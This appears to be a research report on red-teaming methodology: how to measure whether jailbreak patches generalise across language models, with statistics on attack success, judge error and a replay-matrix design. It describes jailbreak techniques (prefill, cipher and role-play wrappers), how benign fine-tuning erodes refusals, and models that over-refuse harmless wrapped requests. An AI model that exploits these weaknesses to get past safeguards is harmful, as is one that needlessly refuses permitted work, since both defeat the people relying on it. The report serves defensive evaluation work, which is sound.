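Unfiltered models differ widely in robustness even on direct requests, so filters can't explain all the differences between systems. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran eight open-weight chat models themselves and gave each the same 288 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of them (two requests), and Mistral AI's Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% (70 requests). In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which used a different test, an older Mistral model complied with about 70% of the harmful requests.

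Filters can't explain these gaps, but factors other than safety fine-tuning still could. *Refuse without Refusal* points out that the developers of such models have not disclosed how they trained them, which makes it hard to tell why the models behave as they do. The experiment that varied only the safety data given to Llama 2 remains better evidence about the cause.

Governments can sometimes test closed models without their filters too. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide how well the models could hack. They found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The assessment does not compare the models' resistance to jailbreaks, but with the same access, the institutes could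 run a set of old jailbreaks on a closed model with its safeguards on and then off, and publish both results.

Outsiders without that access can try to separate the model from the filter when they score the results. Ubicloud leaves out any prompt that a provider's filter blocked before it reached the model, and reports those prompts separately. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts, the filter blocks 40, and 6 of the other 60 succeed. The model's attack success rate is then 10% (6 of 60), not 6% (6 of 100). This is fairer than counting the filter's blocks as refusals by the model, but it doesn't show how the model alone would have responded to the 40 blocked prompts. Those were probably the most obvious attacks, which a well-trained model might also have refused.

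The method also fails if the provider intervenes without telling anyone. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic describes limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. At first, users saw no sign of this. Anthropic apologised after criticism, according to *AI safety controls become transparent*, and its web interface now shows when it switches to the less capable Opus 4.8. Few jailbreak studies ask about building language models, but a hidden intervention like this would invalidate a replay test on any subject, because the tester could record an answer from a weakened or substituted model as evidence about Fable 5.

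### Removing an option from the interface

A company can also stop an attack by changing what programmers can send to the model. Anthropic used to let them write the opening of Claude's reply, which the model then continued. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping introductions and enforcing a format. One of the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro depended on the same option.

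According to the *Model Migration Guide* for programmers who use Claude, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 reject such requests with an error, and programmers should control the format in other ways. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for the change, it blocks every attack, known or new, that directly supplies the start of a reply. Replaying those attacks therefore can't show whether Claude has learned to stop partway through a harmful answer, since they only produce an error message.

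The restriction also applies when another company hosts the model. In a Databricks forum post, *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn describes getting the same kind of error from Claude Opus 4.7 through Databricks' service. People who run downloaded weights don't have this limit because they control all the text the model receives.

### Why a patch reaches some copies and not others

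DeepSeek released a safer version of V4 Pro in August, but downloaded copies of the April version don't change until the people running them install the new one. NVIDIA, which offers the model on its own service, added the August version on 24 August, 11 days after its release, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026). A small firm that built a product on the April version and then moved on to other work might never update it.

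Each host also decides whether to add filters, and some will leave them out to save money or avoid blocking legitimate customers. Concordia found that V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through a guarded interface. The same weights can therefore be fairly safe on one website and easy to jailbreak on another.

People also modify the weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which treats this as a supply-chain risk, found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on the sharing site Hugging Face. If a developer patched one of those four models, the existing derivatives would not change. Their makers would have to rebuild them from the patched version, and the further training could weaken its refusals.

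Cao and colleagues measured how often training on harmless data makes a model comply with more harmful requests. They made 138 modified copies of their eight models using ordinary data, such as everyday instructions, coding tasks and maths problems. They trained each copy on only 1,600 examples and used LoRA for most of them, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In 84 of the 138 copies, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

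| Model | Before the extra training | After general or coding instructions | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |

(The ranges cover LoRA copies trained on different datasets and with different random seeds.)

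The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the kind of data. Llama refused to explain how to rob a bank, and still refused after training on maths problems, but it began to lay out a plan after training on everyday instructions. But the same maths problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points, and copies that differed only in their random seed could be up to 26 points apart. Training all of Llama's weights weakened its refusals more than LoRA did, with compliance between 53.5% and 84.4%. A company that customises a model therefore can't rely on harmless data to keep it safe, or on a test of someone else's copy.

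These figures are for direct requests, so they don't show whether a patch against a particular jailbreak survives the training. For the worst copies this hardly matters, because an attacker would often need no jailbreak. The answers may also be less useful than the rates suggest. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for judging such results alongside the model's capabilities. Cao and colleagues counted incoherent replies separately, but they cut every answer off at 128 tokens, which is long enough to tell whether a model complies but too short to measure how much it can help.

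Models whose refusals have weakened can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but this leads to a refusal less often. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to make this distinction from each original model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the modified copies. At the end of the user's request, the probe still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every copy. Just before the reply began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the copies whose refusals had weakened. The signal at that point was weaker in copies whose compliance had risen more. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that later training easily disturbs safeguards concentrated in the opening of a reply.

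### Whether refused users switch to weaker models

If the people stopped by a patch give up instead of trying another model, it matters less that other models remain unpatched. The Russian-language forum posts about jailbreaking GLM-5.2 show that some people look for a cooperative model, but they don't show that anyone switched to GLM-5.2 because another model refused. FAR.AI's researchers did turn to open-weight models when closed ones refused, but they were building a safety test.

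Both examples are consistent with misusers switching models, and switching takes little effort, so developers can reasonably plan for it, but these examples don't establish that it happens. A company can't find out from its own logs, because they record that a user was refused but not where the user went next. An investigator with one person's conversations from several assistants could check whether a weaker model answered a request that a stronger one had just refused.

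### What open weights make possible

Open weights make patching harder, but they also make much of the research on this problem possible. Cao and colleagues could not have read the internal states of a closed model, and Chang and colleagues could not have retrained one 25 times on different data. Anyone can also repeat an old test on a downloaded copy, which is impossible once a company retires a closed model.

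Developers who publish a model's weights can still have outsiders test it before release. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the Chinese company Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before it came out.

People who run a model themselves can strengthen its safeguards without waiting for the developer. They can add filters, train it further on refusals, or use a method like the one in *Safety Direction Adapter*, which patches an already modified model without training. Results from Cao and colleagues suggest they could also use the original model's probe as a filter on a modified copy. The probe would first need testing against jailbreaks, because it worked less well on requests from unfamiliar sources and earlier research found that jailbreak prompts can look harmless inside a model.

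Some open-weight models also hold up well without a filter. When Latif and colleagues gave the direct requests from SORRY-Bench to three large commercial systems, the unsafe rates were between 3.4% and 5.5%, about the same as the finished OLMo 3 7B's 3.9%. Most of the other small open models in that audit did much worse, so OLMo's result is possible for a small open model but not typical.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks, using five kinds of attack on language models that plan a robot's actions. Without guardrails, 41.9% of malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome when the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 planned the actions, compared with 47.7% for GPT-4o, an older closed model. Every guardrail in the study lowered DeepSeek's rate further, and anyone hosting the model could add one.

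## How to measure unevenness in red-teaming

Published comparisons of models use different attacks, judges, filters and numbers of tries, so a red team can't simply combine them to find out how broadly patches work. It has to run its own test, and much of the work is deciding beforehand how to interpret the results.

### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate describes past attempts, but people use it to draw conclusions about future ones. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to the survival rate in a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years and 40% on the standard drug do, doctors care because these figures estimate the chances of survival for patients outside the trial. An attack success rate likewise estimates the chance that an attack of a certain kind will succeed.

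To define that probability, a team has to decide what counts as success, which harmful requests an attacker might make, and what conditions the attacker works under, such as access to the model and number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues call these choices a threat model. They argue that two success rates are comparable if their threat models match and the judge measures success accurately in both cases. Doctors would learn very little from a trial that compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

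Some published test sets include requests that a well-behaved model should answer. Chu and colleagues compared models using a set of 160 requests, ten of them about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reread those ten and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not in two. Another request in the set asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such requests gets a worse score without being any less safe, so a team should read its test requests and remove any it wouldn't want a model to refuse.

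### One try against fifty

An attack that has a 2% chance of success per try has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries (1 − (1 − 0.02)^50). A tester who gives one model 50 tries and another model one try could therefore report 64% and 2% for two equally robust models.

The paper that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation chose the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

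They also gave Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with settings that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, but much of that jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from the number of tries. If a team allows several tries with a jailbreak, it should allow as many without one.

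Sampling settings can also affect the measured success rate. In a similar experiment on two Llama 2 models, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random.

The figure of 64% depends on every request having the same 2% chance. If one request in 50 succeeds every time and the rest never do, the average is also 2%, and it stays at 2% after 50 tries. If half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half have none, 50 tries give about 43%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how these chances vary between requests and use the result to predict what a persistent attacker could achieve. For large numbers of tries, their rule is:

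share unbroken after *N* tries ≈ (share unbroken after *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^α

"Unbroken" requests are those on which no try has succeeded yet. α describes how the chances of success are spread near zero. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the share of unbroken requests. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries to within 2 percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12 points.

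Feng and colleagues also compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One succeeded more often with a single try, but the other had overtaken it by 15 tries. Since the ranking can change with the number of tries, a team should give every model the same number and report success rates for both one try and the full number.

### A judge that makes more mistakes on one model

Suppose an automated judge reports a success rate of 20% for two models. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it recognises, is 90% for both. Its specificity, the share of safe answers it correctly passes, is 95% for model A and 85% for model B, perhaps because B tends to discuss a harmful topic at length before declining to help. The reported rate combines harmful answers that the judge caught with safe ones that it wrongly flagged:

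reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, this is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. For B, it is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 7%. The judge gave both models the same score, but attacks on A succeeded more than twice as often.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity estimated from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. Each model needs its own labelled sample, because the judge's accuracy can differ between models. Applying an average specificity of 90% to both A and B would give 12.5% for each and hide the difference between them.

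A shared correction can reverse a result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this when comparing two models on biology exam questions. The judges were much worse at marking one model's answers than the other's, and the shared correction gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before relying on any correction.

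The choice of judge can change which model looks more vulnerable to a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

In the audit behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On balanced samples of these answers, four other automated judges did little better than chance on average. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests, but 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Judges would do better in ordinary use, because the audit left out every answer that the first judge had passed, including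 the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The results are still a strong reason to check a judge's accuracy on the answers it flags.

Agreement between judges can't replace human labels, because the judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were consistently wrong. Better instructions help, though. *JailMeter* compares eight published judging methods on the same answers, and those that gave a language model detailed scoring instructions did much better than one that used a simple prompt.

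A team needs to label a fair number of answers from each model. With 200 safe answers labelled, a specificity of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which can shift the corrected success rate by about as much. The labelled answers should come from the test itself. MLCommons seems to have labelled unusually difficult answers, which is why its judge's error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. Maple and colleagues had 859 labelled answers from 12 models, and found that the labels seemed to vary more with the model that wrote the answer than with the annotator. Labelling some answers from every model is therefore probably more useful than having many people label answers from a few.

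A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 safe answers 92% of the time. A model that gives no harmful answers could then appear to fail on nearly every request. In one comparison in the audit, an attack that samples very many answers had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The correction formula applies only to single tries, so when a team reports the chance of at least one success, a person should check the answers the judge counted as successes.

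### No successes in fifty tries

If an attack fails 50 times in a row, its true success rate may still be nearly 6%. The same calculation gave the limit of 0.3% for FAR.AI's 1,000 failed combinations. A table that shows a 0% success rate should also show the upper limit. A tester needs 299 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

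This matters a lot for patched prompts because a developer may conclude that a prompt no longer works after it fails a few times, while an attacker with a script can easily send it several hundred times.

The 50 tries also have to match what the tester wants to measure. Fifty failures with one harmful request are weak evidence about other requests in the same wrapper, and 50 different requests that each fail once could include one that would succeed half the time.

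### The replay matrix

A red team can apply these rules to patched prompts with a replay matrix, a table with a row for each retired prompt and a column for each model. A retired prompt is one that used to work on a particular model but no longer does. The patched version of that model serves as the reference. The design combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately, such as replaying old prompts, testing harmless requests in the same wrappers and correcting for the judge's errors.

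Each row should give the dates when the prompt became public, last worked on the reference model and first failed on it. Each column should give the exact model version, its settings, the interface and the test date. The team should test all the models within a few days of each other, since a developer could update one of them during testing.

Every cell contains the success rate of one prompt on one model, averaged over the same set of harmful requests. The patch gap for a model is then:

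patch gap = (model's average success rate on the retired prompts) − (reference model's average success rate on the same prompts)

If the prompts succeed 70% of the time on model A and 5% on the reference model, A's patch gap is 65 percentage points. A gap near zero means the prompts work about as rarely on A as on the model whose developer blocked them.

MLCommons grades each model by dividing its rate by a reference model's, but that ratio would be unstable here because retired prompts rarely work on the reference model. If a model's rate is 40%, raising the reference rate from 1% to 2% halves the ratio from 40 to 20, but lowers the difference between the rates only from 39 to 38 percentage points.

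The team should choose the retired prompts from one set of runs and measure the reference model on a separate set. A prompt that still works 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so the team could list it as retired. If the team also used those ten failures to measure the reference model, the model would look more robust than it is, and every other model's patch gap would be too large.

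Even with fresh runs, a patch gap can't show that the reference model is safer overall, because the team picked prompts that the reference resists. To compare the models fairly, the team has to repeat the test with A as the reference, using prompts that A's developer has patched. If the gap is about 40 points in both directions, each developer has patched prompts that still work on the other's model. If it is 40 points one way and 5 the other, the model with the larger gap is probably the weaker one. Neither result shows how hard it would be for a determined attacker to find a new jailbreak, which requires measures of time or cost.

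The dates on the rows can help explain a gap. A developer could have included a prompt from 2024 in the safety training of a model released in 2026, but not one that appeared after the release. If a model resists the older prompts but fails on similar newer ones, its developer has probably trained it against known examples. If it resists both equally well, its protection is likely to be more general. The newer prompts may also be stronger, so the team should check that both groups work about equally well on a model released before any of the prompts appeared.

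### Three controls on every prompt

The test needs to include harmful requests without a jailbreak, because some models answer them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that unmodified requests from a well-known benchmark often succeeded on older models and sometimes on newer ones, possibly because developers' policies no longer prohibit some of them. The part of the patch gap due to the old prompts themselves is the other model's Resilience Gap on those prompts minus the reference model's.

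A team can put harmless requests in the same wrappers to find models that react to the wrapper alone, as GPT-3.5 did when it refused to add 1 and 1. Maple and colleagues note that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, so the team should count refusals of harmless requests against a model.

Reworded prompts show whether a patch depends on the old wording. The team keeps the general idea of each prompt, such as a role-play scenario, and changes the language, the setting or the order. It has to finish the rewordings before testing any model and use the same set on every model. If the team kept adjusting the prompts until they worked on one model, that model would look weaker than the rest.

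A rewording can also fail because it is badly written, so the team should test the rewordings on an unpatched model, ideally the earlier version of the reference model. If that version is no longer available, the team can use another model on which the original prompts still work.

The following results are invented to show how the controls work together. The harmless requests are in the original wrappers.

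| Model | Direct requests | Retired prompts, unchanged | Retired prompts, reworded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before the patch | 2% | 80% | 75% | 98% |
| Reference, after the patch | 2% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| A | 2% | 70% | 68% | 98% |
| B | 2% | 6% | 8% | 25% |
| C | 2% | 6% | 8% | 96% |
| D | 45% | 50% | 49% | 98% |

The reference model has a surface patch. The model blocks the old prompts, but rewording them restores most of their success rate. It also refuses harmless requests placed in the original wrappers. The reworded prompts worked 75% of the time before the patch, so they are effective enough to test it.

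B and C both resist the reworded prompts as well. C still answers nearly all the harmless requests, which suggests that it detects harmful intent inside a wrapper and has a general defence. B refuses most of the harmless requests, so it has probably learned to refuse that whole style of prompt. This protects B from the attack, but it also means B often refuses people who want help with an ordinary role-play story.

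Model A has no effective patch, and its patch gap is 65 points, but on the reworded prompts it is only 8 points worse than the reference model. The patch gap alone would greatly exaggerate how much safer the reference model is against anyone willing to edit a prompt.

D has a patch gap of 45 points, but it also answers 45% of the direct requests. The old prompts raise its success rate by 5 points and the reference model's by 3, so they account for only 2 points of the gap. D's developer needs to improve its basic safety training before working on particular jailbreaks.

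Real results will usually be less tidy. The November 2023 patch to GPT-3.5, for instance, fell between a surface patch and a general one.

### Repeats and ordinary context

A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it fully the next time. For most of the prompts that Angell and colleagues tested, all ten answers got nearly the same score, but almost one prompt in five had answers at both ends of the scale. A team that tested one of those prompts only once could record either a complete failure or a complete success. Ten answers per prompt and request is a reasonable minimum, and the team should publish both the average and the highest score.

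Text unrelated to safety can also change the result. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks for seven open-weight models, then replayed the same prompts after adding a system prompt that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Direct harmful requests failed under every system prompt, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed the effect.

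In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the attack more successful than it was with no added personality. That is about what chance would produce, so it is little evidence that a plain model is unusually safe. If the six conditions were equally risky on average, the plain one would have the highest success rate in about one combination in six, and some personality would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21. The size of the changes is more convincing. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind that users share, which changed a 14% success rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

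No personality was reliably safe or dangerous. The conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B by 56 points and of another by 4, and left the third unchanged. The models are all several years old, so the effect on current ones could be smaller. But a patch gap of 10 points means little if changing an assistant's tone moves the success rate by 30, so a team should still run the matrix with no system prompt and with a few ordinary ones, using the same set for every model.

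A hosted assistant may have a long system prompt that outsiders can't remove, so its results reflect both the model and the prompt. The team should record them in a separate column from results for the same model accessed through an API.

Where possible, the team should also test each model with its filters on and off, and count filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Otherwise, the patch gap reflects differences between whole products, which may have little to do with safety fine-tuning.

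### Whether the answers are any good

Two models may comply with the same jailbreak equally often but give answers of very different quality. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They put science questions with known answers, mostly about biology, into 28 jailbreaks and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions asked normally. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when the team let it reason for as long as possible.

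Most of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and part of the difference came from Haiku's failure to decode them. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions about facts. An automated attack that adds text to confuse a filter without changing the question reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. In a small test of a longer agentic task, jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%, so the results for exam questions may not apply to more complicated work.

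Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak. This is a sensible way to estimate what a skilled attacker could get, but a less careful person would probably get worse answers.

A red team can use the same method, with questions that have known answers as the harmless requests in the matrix. These show both whether a model refuses harmless requests and how much ability it keeps. The team should then report how often each model complied with a harmful request and how often the answer was also competent. A small model could have a patch gap of 50 points on the first measure and 10 on the second. The old prompt would then still get past the model's refusals but give an attacker little useful help.

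### How many prompts the matrix needs

Suppose a team combines each of 40 retired jailbreak prompts with each of 25 harmful requests and collects ten answers per combination, for a total of 10,000 answers per model. Attempts that use the same jailbreak prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the team has only 40 largely independent pieces of evidence about retired prompts in general, or fewer if several of the prompts are versions of one trick.

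If the difference between a model and the reference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error on the patch gap is about 11 points. Testing 160 prompts would halve that margin, while collecting 100 answers per prompt instead of ten would hardly reduce it.

Fiedler advises comparing models item by item on the same test. In the matrix, this means calculating the difference between the two models' results for each prompt and then averaging the differences. To estimate the margin of error, the team can repeatedly draw rows at random with replacement, keeping both models' results for each row together, and recalculate the average difference each time. A prompt that is strong on every model then affects both models' results and adds little noise to the comparison.

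### Keeping prompts secret and results checkable

Other researchers can't repeat a test without the prompts, but publishing them helps attackers and lets developers train their models to pass it. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench requires people who submit attacks to release them openly, so that others can reproduce the results. MLCommons publishes its methods, scoring rules and overall results but withholds the attacks, the code and the details of its judge. It keeps the full records and lets authorised auditors and researchers see them under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

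Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Without the records, an outsider could not have noticed that Qwen 2.5 7B had helped generate some of the prompts that MLCommons tested it with. An audit by a member organisation is useful, but one by a group with no connection to the benchmark would be more convincing.

The results of a replay matrix are more sensitive than the original prompts, many of which are already public. A table showing which old prompts still work on which models would save an attacker most of the searching, especially for downloaded models that nobody has updated. A team could publish each model's patch gap and averages for broad types of prompt, and send individual results only to that model's developer.

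Withholding results also has a downside. MLCommons doesn't yet publish each model's results by type of harm, but child-safety experts told it that the results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse.

The reworded prompts should stay secret for longer than the originals. Once a developer has them, it can train against their wording too, after which they can't be used to distinguish a surface patch from a general one. A team could give developers half of the reworded prompts and a description of the weakness, and keep the other half to test the fix. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole set before testing. An auditor who later received the prompts could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had replaced any after seeing the results.

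Testing a hosted model reveals the prompts to the company that runs it. MLCommons left closed models out of its first full release partly for this reason, and partly because their terms of service may prohibit such tests. The audit of judges also excluded closed models, because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Before starting, a red team should therefore get the company's permission and agree on how long it may keep the prompts. Otherwise, the company could suspend the team's account halfway through a column, or patch the remaining prompts before the team has tried them.
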